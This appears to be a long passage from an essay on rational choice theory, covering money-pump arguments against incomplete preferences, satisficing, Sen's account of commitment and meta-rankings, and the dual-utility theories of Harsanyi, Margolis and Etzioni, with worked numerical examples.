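The graduate can protect herself with a policy that Thornley (2023) suggests in *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on whether advanced AI systems would have to maximise expected utility. Under this policy, an agent never chooses an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. If the graduate gives up the law job with the raise, she will not later accept it without the raise. The recruiter's four proposals fail too, because once she has refused the law job at $500 less, she won't accept it at $1,000 less, and once she has refused the orchestra at full pay, she won't accept it at lower pay. She ends up with either the original law job or the orchestra at full pay.

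The policy never requires her to act against a preference, provided that she knows which offers are coming, can reason ahead, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose it did require this, after she had turned down A and had to choose between B and C. The policy rules out B because B is worse than A, but she prefers B to C. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. She would have foreseen that both remaining options were worse than A, and would have taken A.

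The professor with the cyclic preferences can't use this defence. She could keep contract A for free only by refusing C at the dean's last offer, although she prefers C to A. Money-pump arguments are therefore much stronger against cycles than against gaps.

A drawback of the policy is that it makes the graduate's choice depend on offers that are no longer available. Two graduates with identical preferences and the same two job offers might have to choose differently because one of them turned down a raise last week. Gustafsson objects that the lost raise is a sunk cost. If the graduate does not prefer the orchestra to the law job, he sees nothing irrational about her taking the law job now, whatever she gave up earlier.

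I think the policy survives this objection.

Gustafsson has to show that someone with gaps in her preference ranking must be irrational, while Thornley only has to show that she can avoid losses without acting against her preferences. She relies on past offers only when her present preferences don't settle the choice, and she gives up nothing she cares about by doing so.

The assumption that she knows the offers in advance matters more. Suppose she turns down the law job with the raise and joins the orchestra, which unexpectedly closes. Her only options are now the law job without the raise and no job at all. Both are worse than the offer she turned down, so the policy forbids both and gives her no guidance.

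Following the policy may also make her look as if she had a complete ranking. After giving up the law job with the raise for the orchestra, she will always choose the orchestra over the law job without the raise, just as if she preferred it. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves that a related rule prevents sure losses even under uncertainty. It also examines whether the gaps in an agent's ranking would eventually disappear from its behaviour, and concludes that some always remain. None close unless new options appear, and even then the number of mutually incomparable options limits how many can close.

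Several theorists reject completeness as a requirement of rationality. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists Robert Aumann, Truman Bewley and Michael Mandler among them. In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), Bradley argues that rationality does not require transitivity either. He requires only that if a person ranks each option in a series at least as high as the next, they do not strictly prefer the last to the first. This condition rules out cyclic preferences like the professor's but allows incomplete ones like the graduate's.

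### Maximising without a best option

In 1997, Sen distinguished optimising from maximising. Optimising means choosing an option that is at least as good as every other available option, while maximising means choosing an option to which no available option is preferred. For someone with a preference ordering, the two coincide. The graduate cannot optimise when she chooses between the law firm and the orchestra, because neither is at least as good as the other. She can still maximise by taking either, because she does not prefer the one she turns down.

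Sen illustrated the point with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which is better. The donkey has no permissible choice if it has to optimise, but if it only has to maximise, it may eat from either haystack and must not starve.

If the dean offers all three contracts at once, the professor can't maximise even in Sen's sense, because for each contract there is another she prefers. If only maximising behaviour in Sen's sense is rational, it follows that the professor is irrational, but not that the graduate is. Becker's sense also rules out the graduate, because it requires a well-ordered function.

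### Satisficing

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s that people often look for an option that is good enough, which he called satisficing. A simple version works as follows:

1. Set a threshold for what is good enough.
2. Look at the options one at a time.
3. Take the first one that reaches the threshold.
4. If none does, take the best one seen.

Suppose a tenant views flats in alphabetical order and takes the first one she scores at 7 or higher. She would score Ash Road 6, Birch Road 8 and Cedar Road 9. She rejects Ash Road, takes Birch Road and never sees Cedar Road, which she would have liked more.

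If she always searches in alphabetical order, a utility function fits her choices perfectly. One such function assigns 4 to Birch Road, 3 to Cedar Road, 2 to Elm Road and 1 to Ash Road. Whichever of these flats are available, she takes the one with the highest number. But the numbers mostly reflect the order of her search, so Birch Road gets a higher number than Cedar Road even though she would score Cedar Road higher.

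If she views the flats in reverse order, she takes Elm Road. The flats, her tastes and her threshold are the same, but a utility function must now give Elm Road the highest number to match her choice. No single function of the flats therefore fits both searches. An economist could use a separate function for each search order, which would help if the order were observable, for example from how a website sorts its listings.

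A defender of maximisation can reply that the tenant is maximising once we count the time and effort of searching. Suppose the next flat is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 10, and she can always return to one she has seen. If her best flat so far scores t, one more viewing improves on it by (10 − t)²/20 points on average, which is 0.45 when t = 7. So if the time and effort of each viewing are as bad for her as losing 0.45 points, her best threshold is exactly 7. Isaac similarly allows that a seemingly rigid rule may be the best response to the effort of reconsidering each case.

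But to make this calculation, she has to know the range of flats on the market and the cost of each viewing. If she doesn't, she has to spend time finding out, and decide how much time to spend on that. At some point she has to stop without having calculated that this is the best time to stop. It seems odd to call her irrational for that.

### Whether consistency is enough, or even needed

A person can choose consistently and still be irrational. If a utility function u represents everything she wants, then −u gives the highest number to whatever she wants least. If she maximised −u, she would pass every test of consistency and do as badly as possible by her own standards. Isaac makes the related point that rigid habits can produce consistent choices without any thought.

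Rationality also does not require consistency over time. Isaac notes that rational people may reassess their beliefs and values. Someone who gives up meat after learning how farms treat animals will refuse a steak she would once have ordered, but this does not show that she is irrational.

Some inconsistencies, like the cake eater's, disappear when the options are described differently. Gustafsson discusses a man who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains would make him a coward, so his preferences seem to form a cycle. Gustafsson removes the cycle by distinguishing two outcomes, staying at home and being a coward, and staying at home without being one. Gustafsson's rule is that two outcomes are the same exactly when rationality requires a person to be indifferent between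 them.

To apply this rule, we must already know what it is rational to care about. Gustafsson thinks it is rational to care about cowardice, but irrational to care about having been money-pumped for its own sake, or about sticking to a plan merely because one adopted it. Someone who values keeping her resolutions would disagree, and if she is right, she can describe her options in a way that blocks some of his money pumps. So we can't use a money-pump argument to determine which motives are reasonable, because the argument relies on an answer to that question.

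Sen, as quoted by DesRoches and Wells, defines rationality as subjecting one's choices, including one's goals and values, to "reasoned scrutiny". This definition handles the vegetarian and the man who maximises −u better than a consistency test does. But it is much less precise, and an economist with only a record of someone's purchases could not use it to tell whether that person was rational.

### Duty against self-interest

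The disagreement matters most for people who have no settled way of weighing duty against self-interest. Broome wrote in 1992 that such people "are not acting on any rational principles at all". Isaac disagrees, arguing that someone who has a carefully considered ethical theory and knows how to pursue her own interests efficiently acts on rational principles whichever of the two she follows on a given day. She lacks only a principle for choosing between them, and Isaac doubts that any rational principle could settle the proper balance.

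Some cases support Broome. Suppose that on Monday Bonnie gives up $100 to spare a friend a one-hour wait, and on Friday she leaves another friend waiting for five hours to save $20. If she had done the opposite on both days, she would have been $80 better off and her friends would have waited four hours less in total. Because she made each choice without regard to the other, she did worse at both saving money and sparing her friends' time.

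She can avoid such losses without a fixed exchange rate between money and her friends' time, which leaves some room for Isaac's view. Suppose instead that on Monday she gives up $100 to spare a friend five hours, and on Friday she refuses to give up $20 to spare another friend four hours. No fixed rate fits both choices, since Monday's implies an hour is worth at least $20 and Friday's implies it is worth at most $5. Yet doing the opposite on both days would have saved her $80 and cost her friends an extra hour, so she would not have done better on both money and time.

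As Bonnie makes more of these choices, avoiding losses of both money and time pushes her towards a single rate of exchange between them. Suppose she does the $100 favour and refuses two $20 favours. She pays $100 and her friends wait eight hours. If she had refused the expensive favour and done both cheap ones, she would have paid $40 and her friends would have waited five hours. But this reasoning assumes that only the total amounts of money and waiting matter. If she has promised one friend to be on time and promised the other nothing, their hours are not interchangeable, and she may have a good reason to treat them differently.

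## Sen's argument from commitment

Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977), the best-known critique of the single utility function, centres on people who sometimes put duty before their own interests. Sen observes that economists give a person one preference ordering and take it to reflect her interests, represent her welfare, summarise what she thinks should be done, and describe what she actually does. These four things can differ, and when they do, no single ordering can represent them all. Sen thinks that someone who has no use for these distinctions may choose consistently but must be a bit of a fool.

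Sen begins with the economist Francis Edgeworth, who in 1881 based economics on the assumption that people act purely out of self-interest. Edgeworth didn't believe this of people in general, and called the typical person of his century "an impure egoist, a mixed utilitarian", but he thought the assumption was good enough for war and contracts. The main alternative he considered was that people act for the good of everyone, which seemed far-fetched in a negotiation. Sen replies that people also act for groups in between, such as their families, neighbours and social classes.

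Later economists made self-interest true by definition. If a person picks x when she could have had y, they say she has revealed a preference for x and define her personal utility as a number that is higher for x than for y. Anyone who chooses consistently then maximises her own utility, whether she is an egoist, an altruist or a political militant. Sen calls this an "enchanted world of definitions". It moves from the representation claim to what sounds like a discovery about human motives, without any evidence for it.

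### Sympathy and commitment

Sen distinguishes two ways of caring about other people. If hearing about torture makes you feel ill, that is sympathy, because other people's suffering lowers your own welfare. If it doesn't make you feel worse, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, that is commitment.

Sen considers action from sympathy egoistic in an important sense. A woman who cheers up a miserable friend because the friend's misery depresses her also makes herself feel better. Economists can include sympathy in their existing models by letting one person's welfare depend on another's. But feeling sympathy doesn't prove that someone acts from it, since she might have helped anyway. Mark Peacock distinguishes contemplative from active sympathy in Sen's essay, and argues that Sen's idea of egoism makes sympathy harder to fit into standard rational choice theory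 than it seems.

Commitment has a narrow and a broad definition. In the narrow sense, a person shows commitment when she chooses an action that she expects to leave her worse off than an available alternative. Someone who loses money on an investment she expected to be profitable has therefore not shown commitment. The broad definition adds cases where duty and welfare happen to agree. Suppose Bonnie has promised to babysit and would feel so guilty about breaking her promise that babysitting is also the best evening for her. If she would have babysat even without the guilt, she is still acting from commitment. Sen admits that it is hard to establish what a person would have done otherwise, even when that person is oneself.

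Sen's most dramatic case comes from George Bernard Shaw's play *The Devil's Disciple*, in which Richard Dudgeon is ready to hang in another man's place. The man's wife assumes Richard is acting out of sympathy for her husband or love for her. He denies both and says only that he could not take his own neck out of the noose and put another man's into it.

In a gentler example, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second immediately takes the large apple. The first complains that this was unfair. The second asks which apple the first would have taken, and the first says the smaller one, of course. The second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, because that is the one he got.

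The second boy would be right if the first had been willing to take the small apple out of sympathy. Someone who is happier when the other boy has the large apple gets what he wants whoever chooses. Sen concludes from the first boy's anger that his motive was probably commitment.

The story is decent evidence that the first boy's motive was not sympathy, but it doesn't show that he would be acting against his preferences by taking the small apple. He may have been counting on the second boy's good manners to get the large apple for himself, and he loses nothing by saying afterwards that he would have taken the small one. Geoffrey Brennan doubts that the story shows what commitment is. Peacock examines an account on which the first boy is following a norm, presumably that whoever chooses should leave the better apple. That would explain why he is angry about how the second boy behaved, and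 not just about the size of his apple. But an economist could then describe the outcomes by who chose as well as by who got which apple, and give the boy a utility function over those outcomes.

Sen concedes that commitment matters little in most shopping, apart from the occasional boycott. He thinks it matters much more in paying for public goods such as roads and parks, and at work, where no employer can supervise and reward every bit of effort. Economists had designed schemes to stop people from lying about how much they would benefit from a park, on the assumption that people will lie whenever they gain from it. Sen mocks this assumption with a story about a man who asks the way to the railway station. A local points him to the post office instead and asks him to post a letter there. The man agrees, intending to open the letter and look for valuables.

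### Four orderings for one evening

Suppose Bonnie has three options. She can go out and leave the parents without a sitter, pay her sister to take her place and go out, or babysit as she promised. She might have all these orderings at once:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Her interests, leaving out sympathy** | Go out | Send her sister | Babysit |
| **Her welfare, including sympathy** | Send her sister | Go out | Babysit |
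| **What she does** | Send her sister | Babysit | Go out |
| **What she thinks she should do** | Babysit | Send her sister | Go out |

If Bonnie felt no sympathy, she would be best off going out without paying her sister to babysit. But thinking about the stranded parents would spoil her evening by more than the money is worth, so her welfare is highest if she sends her sister. If her sister is busy, Bonnie babysits, although she would enjoy going out more even with the parents on her mind. Commitment can explain that choice, but sympathy can't. Bonnie also thinks she ought to babysit in person because the parents asked for her, but she still sends her sister when her sister is free.

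Each row is a preference ordering over three options, so each has a utility function. A function for what Bonnie does predicts her choices perfectly. But an economist who also used it to measure her welfare would conclude that she is better off babysitting than going out, which is false. Sen objects to inferring a person's welfare, or her moral views, from a function that only describes her choices. His argument does not refute the representation claim, and he accepts that committed people can choose consistently.

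### Ranking the rankings

In 1955, John Harsanyi assigned each person two preference orderings. Her "subjective" preferences are the ones she actually has, and her "ethical" preferences show which society she would choose if she had an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) points out that this doesn't tell us what she will do when the two conflict. Sen adds that two orderings are still too few. A worker who joins a strike out of loyalty to her colleagues, and loses pay as a result, may be pursuing neither her own welfare nor everyone's.

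Sen proposes a meta-ranking, which ranks all the orderings of a person's possible actions, for example by how moral it would be to act on each ordering. Bonnie's three actions have six possible orderings, or 13 if ties are allowed. In Sen's illustration, the most moral ordering comes first, followed by the one the person acts on, then the one based on her welfare, and then the one based on her interests without sympathy. Bonnie's table fits this pattern if we read it from the bottom up.

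The most moral ordering alone would show only what Bonnie should do. The meta-ranking also shows that acting on her sympathy would be better than ignoring it, even though neither would make her keep her promise in person. Sen does not require a meta-ranking to be complete, and expects that many are not. It also does not have to be about morality. For example, a smoker who wishes she enjoyed smoking less is ranking one set of preferences above another.

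An observer of Bonnie's choices could learn at most what she does, so Sen wants economists to use conversation and introspection too. Silva-Leander (2024), in *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, tries to infer more from choices, using alternative axioms of revealed preference for people who don't consistently maximise a utility function.

Asking someone to compare orderings can show how strong her preferences are. Suppose she ranks a concert above a film and a film above a walk. This ranking doesn't show how much more she likes the concert than the film. We could ask her which is closer to her own ranking, one that swaps the concert and the film or one that swaps the film and the walk. If she picks the second, the gap between the concert and the film is the larger one. Sen says that going on to rankings of rankings of rankings lets us measure these gaps as precisely as we like. He credits the result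 to discussions with the economist Ken Binmore, which they had not yet written up.

### Acting as if on other preferences

Meta-rankings grew out of an earlier essay, Sen (1974), in *Choice, Ordering and Morality*, about the prisoner's dilemma. In the version with caps, Rose and Bill each decide whether to give a cap away, and each gains 1 more by keeping it, whatever the other does. Sen compared three orderings of the outcomes, which for Rose are:

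| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-interested** | Only Bill gives | Both give | Neither gives | Only Rose gives |
| **Assurance** | Both give | Only Bill gives | Neither gives | Only Rose gives |
| **Other-regarding** | Both give | Only Rose gives | Only Bill gives | Neither gives |

With the self-interested ordering, she keeps her cap whatever Bill does. With the assurance ordering, she gives it if she expects him to give his and keeps it if she expects him to keep his. With the other-regarding ordering, she gives it whatever he does. One moral ranking would put the other-regarding ordering first, the assurance ordering second and the self-interested ordering last.

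Suppose Rose and Bill are both self-interested, but each acts as if they had the other-regarding ordering. Both give, and each gains 3 instead of the 1 they would have gained by acting on their self-interested ordering. By that ordering, they get their second-best outcome instead of their third-best. Sen concluded that people should encourage one another to have moral preferences, or at least to act as if they did.

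Sympathy alone does not easily produce these orderings. Suppose again that Rose counts each unit of Bill's gain as worth *a* units of her own. To have the other-regarding ordering, she must prefer being the only one to give, which she values at 4*a*, to Bill being the only one, which she values at 4. So *a* must be above 1, meaning she cares more about Bill's gain than her own. No value of *a* gives her the assurance ordering, because she gives if *a* is above 1/3 and keeps her cap if it is below, whatever Bill does. With these payoffs, then, a wish to give if and only if Bill does can't be a fixed concern for his gain, and looks more like a sense of fairness.

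The assurance ordering also doesn't guarantee cooperation. Sen thought that two people who had it, and knew this about each other, would both cooperate. Macintosh (1991), in *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*, objects that this isn't enough if they choose in secret. Each will cooperate only if they expect the other to, and neither has an independent basis for that expectation. Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, likewise notes that in Sen's assurance game both "everyone cooperates" and "everyone defects" are stable.

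Macintosh also asks why a self-interested person would start acting on the other-regarding ordering. If Bill's choice doesn't depend on hers, Rose loses 1 by giving, even if she calls it acting on another ordering. She could instead adopt a policy of giving only to people with the same policy, which might persuade Bill to give. But once he has given, she gains 4 by keeping her cap and only 3 by giving it. Macintosh thinks she has to replace her preferences with ones that make her want to cooperate with people like herself, and to defect against people who always cooperate or always defect. She has a self-interested reason to make this change, and afterwards cooperating with such people best satisfies her new preferences. This requires that the players know each other's preferences, and Macintosh leaves open whether people can change their preferences at will. Sen relied instead on upbringing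 and social pressure, which don't require each person to see a private advantage in changing.

Unconditional cooperation can also lead to too much cooperation. Hammond gives the example of voting, where it is rarely best for everyone to turn out. Suppose that when a share γ of a large population cooperates, everyone gains 4γ − 2γ², and each cooperator loses 1. The average net gain is then 3γ − 2γ². It is 0 if nobody cooperates and peaks at 1.125 when three quarters do, but falls to 1 if everybody cooperates unconditionally.

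### Whose goals a committed person acts on

In 1985 Sen split the idea of self-interest into three assumptions:

- Self-centred welfare: a person's welfare depends only on her own consumption.
- Self-welfare goal: her only goal is her own welfare.
- Self-goal choice: in every choice, she pursues only her own goals.

Sympathy violates the assumption of self-centred welfare. Someone who gives up comfort for a cause she believes in violates the assumption of self-welfare goal, but may still be pursuing her own goal. Sen's most controversial suggestion is that people sometimes violate self-goal choice too.

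Unselfish goals do not get people out of a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that Rose wants only to raise money for an animal shelter and Bill only for a library, and the numbers are thousands of dollars for each charity. Rose raises more for the shelter by defecting, whatever Bill does, and the same holds for Bill and the library. So both defect, and each charity gets $1,000 instead of the $3,000 it would have received if both had cooperated. If Rose cooperates because she does not think she should pursue her goal at the expense of Bill's, she violates self-goal choice.

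The philosopher Philip Pettit replied in 2005 by distinguishing two sorts of commitment. In goal-modifying commitment, Rose changes her goals in light of Bill's, so that she now wants money for the library as well as the shelter. A utility function can represent this by giving the library some weight. In goal-displacing commitment, she acts on Bill's goal without making it hers, and no function of her own goals will represent what she does. Pettit doubts that anybody acts this way, because to act intentionally a person must have a goal and believe that her action serves it. If Rose deliberately raises money for the library, then doing so is one of her goals.

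Sen answers in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) with the example of a plane passenger enjoying the sun in a window seat. Her neighbour asks her to lower the shade so he can see his screen to play a computer game. She thinks the game is a waste of time, but she lowers the shade. Sen says she is following a rule of letting other people get on with their lives, and has not adopted his playing the game as her own goal.

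Pettit could say that her goal is to be considerate. If every reason for acting counts as a goal, he is right, but then self-goal choice is true by definition, as self-interest was for the economists Sen criticised. If a goal is a state of affairs that someone tries to bring about, her rule may not be a goal. Suppose that by rudely refusing she could shame two other passengers into lowering their shades for their neighbours. She would refuse if her goal were for people to be considerate, but she will lower the shade if she has a rule about her own conduct. Philosophers call such reasons agent-relative because they depend on who is acting, and Peacock argues that commitment is connected to them in a way Sen never made explicit. A defender of a single function could still fit her choice by giving her the goal of not being rude herself on this occasion, but the economist would have to know her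 rule before knowing which goal to write down.

Hausman avoids this dispute by defining preference more broadly, as a ranking that takes account of everything the person considers relevant, including her duties. Bonnie therefore prefers babysitting to breaking her promise, and commitment is one of the things that shape her preferences. This definition lets economists go on predicting choices from preferences and beliefs. But they can no longer assume that people are better off when they get what they prefer, and Hausman accepts this. He and Sen therefore agree that one ordering can't serve all four purposes. Their disagreement about the word is mild, because Sen says in *Rational Fools* that he has no strong views on the correct use of "preference", as long as people don't use it in two senses at once.

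Peacock defends Sen's stronger language, in which committed people choose against their preferences. *Sen's Apples* describes one type of commitment as binding oneself to social norms at the expense of one's own benefit. This fits how it feels to stay in when you would love to go out. But Hausman can agree that Bonnie gives up a benefit. To refute him, Peacock would need a case in which Bonnie still ranks going out higher after counting her duty, yet stays in, and it is hard to say what her reason would be.

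The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gave a more promising defence in 2001. She argued that a person has to settle whom she is acting as before she can work out what it is rational to do. If Rose thinks of herself as one of a pair, she asks what "we" should do, concludes that both should cooperate, and does her part. The reason belongs to both of them, so she isn't serving Bill's goal in place of her own.

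Pettit could reply that Rose has made their combined gain her own goal. In the prisoner's dilemma this leads to the same choice, because cooperating raises the combined gain by 2 whatever Bill does. So her choice in this game can't show whether Pettit or Anderson is right, though some games with several good outcomes can distinguish a shared goal from reasoning as a team.

### Whether a meta-ranking is a single ordering after all

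Etzioni's case for treating morality as a separate source of value implies an objection to Sen. If a ranking of rankings determines what a person does, it is one master ordering, and a single utility function can still represent her.

This is correct if Bonnie always acts on the ordering she ranks highest. She would then always do what she thinks she should, and a function that assigns 3 to babysitting, 2 to sending her sister and 1 to going out would predict her choices. But a meta-ranking ranks orderings, and Bonnie needs a further rule to get from the meta-ranking to an action, which Sen doesn't provide. He says his structure is not a theory, and that people could use it to build different theories.

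Suppose Bonnie does the most moral thing available unless it would leave her more than 4 points of welfare below the best she could do, in which case she does whatever is best for her. If she gets 10 points from sending her sister, 8 from going out and 5 from babysitting, she acts exactly as in the table. When her sister is free, babysitting would leave her 5 points below her best option, so she sends her sister. When her sister is busy, the gap is only 3 points, so she babysits. Her choices fit a single function, even though two orderings and a rule produce them.

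Now suppose that she has no sympathy for the parents, so that going out is worth 10, sending her sister 7 and babysitting 5. The same rule gives:

- Babysit or send her sister: babysitting costs her 2 points, so she babysits.
- Send her sister or go out: sending her sister costs her 3 points, so she sends her.
- Babysit or go out: babysitting costs her 5 points, so she goes out.

These choices form a cycle, so no utility function over the three options can represent them. Yet her moral and welfare orderings are both complete and transitive, and she ranks the moral one higher. The objection therefore fails as a point of logic, because a person can have a meta-ranking without having a single ordering of her actions.

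Sen's defenders may not welcome this example, since Bonnie's cyclic preferences expose her to money pumps. She could avoid that by giving moral importance a fixed weight against welfare, and then one utility function would represent her preferences again.

Macintosh thinks that a person with a selfish ordering of outcomes and a moral ordering of actions is "conflicted, not moral". Rose would prefer to exploit Bill on her selfish ordering and to cooperate with him on her moral one. There is no contradiction if the selfish ordering only records how well off each outcome would leave her. But if she is inclined to act on both orderings, something has to settle which one she follows. Adding a ranking of meta-rankings would not help, because we could ask again why she acts on whichever comes top. However many rankings she has, she needs a behavioural function to get from them to an action, and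 maximising a single utility function is only one possible behavioural function.

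## Theories that give a person two utilities

When different actions maximise a person's two utility functions, something has to determine which action she takes. The economist John Harsanyi, the political scientist Howard Margolis and the sociologist Amitai Etzioni each gave people two functions. In Harsanyi's theory only one of them guides action, in Margolis's a person divides a budget between them, and in Etzioni's she somehow balances them.

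### Harsanyi's impartial preferences

Harsanyi's subjective and ethical functions both rank whole societies, including how well each member lives. A person forms her ethical function by imagining that she has an equal chance of being anyone in a society, with that member's tastes as well as their income.

This equal chance turns each society into a lottery. If her ethical preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, she ranks these lotteries by expected utility. With n people, she has a 1/n chance of being each of them, so the expected utility is the average of everyone's utilities:

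E = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

Harsanyi reached this result "without any additional ethical postulates", as *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes him.

Suppose a landlord has nine tenants and the town is voting on a rent cap. Without the cap, his utility is 10 and each tenant's is 4, for an average of 4.6. With the cap, his utility is 7 and each tenant's is 5, for an average of 5.2. His ethical function ranks the cap higher, but his subjective function may not. Harsanyi thought someone could, without contradiction, morally disapprove of an unequal distribution and still fight to keep it because it makes him richer.

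The landlord acts on his subjective preferences more or less by definition, because they are the preferences he actually has. They can already include concern for his tenants. If his conscience persuades him to vote for the cap, his subjective preferences favour the cap. Harsanyi doesn't explain when a moral judgement will change a person's subjective preferences in this way. So the landlord has two functions, but only one represents his choices, and the other represents what he thinks when he is being impartial.

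The ethical function also requires comparing different people's utilities. The unit of a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale is arbitrary, so the landlord's utilities would describe his choices equally well if they were all multiplied by four. But the average would then be 7.6 without the cap and 7.3 with it, so his ethical function would rank the cap lower. Harsanyi's solution is for the landlord to imagine being each tenant. *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons* objects that the landlord can't fully do this if a tenant has traits he couldn't acquire without becoming a different person. It proposes basing the comparison on sympathy, an attitude of care towards the tenant.

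People also don't seem to judge a society's income distribution as they would a lottery. *To Be or not To Be Involved* (2006) used a questionnaire to compare how people rank risky money payoffs with how they rank distributions of income among several people. The rankings differed systematically, whatever the respondents' cultural background. This doesn't refute Harsanyi, who was defining an ideal attitude, but it suggests that we can't infer someone's ethical preferences from the gambles she prefers.

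### Margolis's two spenders

In *Selfishness, Altruism, and Rationality* (1982), Margolis tries to explain why people volunteer, give money away and vote, even though one vote makes almost no difference. He proposes that a person, whom he calls Smith, contains two selves, each with a utility function that affects what Smith does. S-Smith cares only about Smith's own welfare, while G-Smith cares about the welfare of Smith's group as Smith sees it, which may differ from what the other members want for themselves.

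In Margolis's theory, the two selves share one budget. Musialik and Musialik (2019) explain in *Multiple Utility Concepts* that he treats both kinds of spending as "internally public", because each self's purchases affect the other's utility.

Two fair-share rules, which Crawl Across the Ocean's *69. Selfishness, Altruism and Rationality, Part 2* (2010) quotes from the book, determine how Smith divides his money:

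- The larger the share of his resources he has spent unselfishly, the more weight he gives to his selfish interests.
- The more good his next dollar would do for the group, compared with spending it on himself, the more he tends to act unselfishly.

Let G′ be the value to G-Smith of one more dollar for the group, S′ the value to S-Smith of one more dollar for himself, and W the weight on his selfish interests. Smith keeps giving as long as G′ is greater than W × S′, and stops when

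G′ = W × S′

Suppose Smith has $1,000 a month to divide between himself and a flood-relief fund. An extra dollar for himself is worth 1,000 divided by his private spending, which is 1 if he keeps everything and 2 if he keeps $500. An extra dollar for the fund is always worth 3, because his gift is too small to change how much the fund needs money. Margolis's rules require only that W rise with the share given away, so let W be 12 times that share.

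| Gift | Private spending | W | S′ | W × S′ | Compared with G′ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | Give more |
| $100 | $900 | 1.2 | 1.11 | 1.33 | Give more |
| $200 | $800 | 2.4 | 1.25 | 3.00 | Stop |
| $300 | $700 | 3.6 | 1.43 | 5.14 | Gave too much |

He gives $200. If a flood then raises the value of a dollar to the fund from 3 to 12, he gives $500, at which point W is 6 and S′ is 2. If his weight had stayed at 2.4, he would have given $800. The rising weight therefore lets him give more in an emergency without giving nearly everything. Margolis argues that evolution could sustain this limited altruism more easily than unlimited altruism, because selfish people would find it harder to exploit.

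If Smith's income doubles to $2,000 and the fund's need returns to normal, he gives $667, a third of his income, up from a fifth. Margolis also expects richer people to give away a larger share. He speculates that this helped to create ruling castes, because people who organised irrigation or defence kept some of the gains, became richer, and so put even more of their resources into public life.

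The model can also explain why the same person may be selfish in business and public-spirited in public office. G′ is low for a manufacturer in a competitive market, who can do little for the public by selling things that customers don't want, and high for a senior official, whose decisions can affect the whole country. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock had described this "bifurcated man" as a paradox, but his behaviour is consistent under Margolis's rules.

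The evidence for the model is thinner. Crawl Across the Ocean credits it with predicting that people would behave very differently in the same prisoner's dilemma depending on whether it was called the "Wall Street Game" or the "Community Game". But neither fair-share rule includes the game's name, so the model makes this prediction only if we add that the name changes how much good the players think they can do by cooperating. *Cognition and Extended (NSNX) Rational Choice* (Margolis, 2004) tests a related model on archived data from two series of public goods experiments, in which players divide money between themselves and a common pool. Each of the three tests supported a conjecture drawn from the model, but also revealed what Margolis calls "a cognitive complication".

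### Whether Smith has one utility function after all

Musialik and Musialik conclude that Margolis unintentionally returns to a single utility. Smith can set the two marginal values equal only if he measures both on the same scale, which Margolis says he does. If he can do that, every way of dividing his budget has one overall value.

The flood-relief example supports them. Suppose we double all of G-Smith's numbers, so that G′ is 6. G-Smith still ranks everything in the same order, but Smith now gives $333 instead of $200 unless we also double W. So W also converts between the two selves' scales.

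We can even write down a single function that gives the same answer. With both amounts in hundreds of dollars, multiply the gift by the fourth power of private spending:

- Giving $100: 1 × 9⁴ = 6,561
- Giving $200: 2 × 8⁴ = 8,192
- Giving $300: 3 × 7⁴ = 7,203

The function peaks at $200, as before. The flood lowers the exponent from 4 to 1, which moves the peak to $500. An economist who knew how badly the fund needed money could therefore predict Smith's gifts from this $1,000 without mentioning two selves.

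But this function depends on what Smith himself gives, not just on how much money he and the fund end up with. Margolis thinks this difference is essential. According to *68. Selfishness, Altruism and Rationality, Part 1* (2010), he distinguishes wanting others to have more from wanting to contribute one's fair share, which he calls participation. A man who gives $10 to charity must want something besides the charity having $10 more.

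A tax shows why this matters. Suppose the government takes $100 of Smith's $1,000 and gives it to the fund. If he doesn't count the tax as unselfish spending, he gives another $180 himself, because 18% of his income makes W 2.16, S′ is 1.39, and their product is 3. He keeps $720 and the fund gets $280. He could have chosen this split before the tax, but he preferred to keep $800 and give the fund $200. After the tax, he could still keep $800 and leave the fund with $200 by giving only $100, but he no longer chooses to.

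These choices break the weak axiom of revealed preference if we describe the options by how much money Smith and the fund end up with, so no utility function over those amounts can represent the choices. The function above can still represent them because it doesn't count the tax as a gift.

Musialik and Musialik are right that Margolis's theory puts Smith's options on one scale. A defender of a single utility function can accept Margolis's whole model, but has to let the function depend on Smith's own part in helping the fund. The two selves may still help explain Smith's choices, because they give a reason why he becomes more protective of his own interests as he gives more, which the formula with the fourth power doesn't.

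### Etzioni's case for a separate moral utility

Etzioni (1986), in *The Case for a Multiple-Utility Conception*, argues that people pursue at least two sources of value, pleasure and morality, which cannot be reduced to a common scale. He developed the theory in a 1988 book, *The Moral Dimension*. A person assigns each situation one utility for the satisfaction it gives her and another for how well it fits her moral commitments. Etzioni calls the sense of having met those commitments "affirmation".

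People draw this distinction in ordinary speech when they say they would like to see a film but ought to visit a friend in hospital. Rowen and Dietrich (2004), in *Incorporating Ethics into Economics*, give religious fasting as another example. A believer may be glad she fasted even though she didn't enjoy it.

Etzioni argues that none of the three meanings economists give to "utility" can capture this:

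- Pleasure-utility is a person's own satisfaction. It wrongly predicts that she will never choose a less satisfying option because she thinks it is right.
- Interdependent utility adds the satisfaction she gets from other people's pleasure. But people who make sacrifices often feel that they have lost something. If economists insist that they must have gained some hidden satisfaction, no action could ever count against the theory.
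- X-utility is just whatever number represents her ranking. Etzioni objects that it has no empirical content.

Etzioni's objection to X-utility is his weakest. Musialik and Musialik (2017), in *Koncepcje użyteczności wielokrotnej*, reply that the theory can be tested even though its utility number stands for nothing we can observe. The theory requires a complete and transitive ranking, and people's choices can show that they don't have one. The holiday questionnaire, in which most people gave some intransitive answers, is one such test. But Musialik and Musialik agree with Etzioni about the other two meanings of utility, and they add that X-utility doesn't explain why people rank things as they do.

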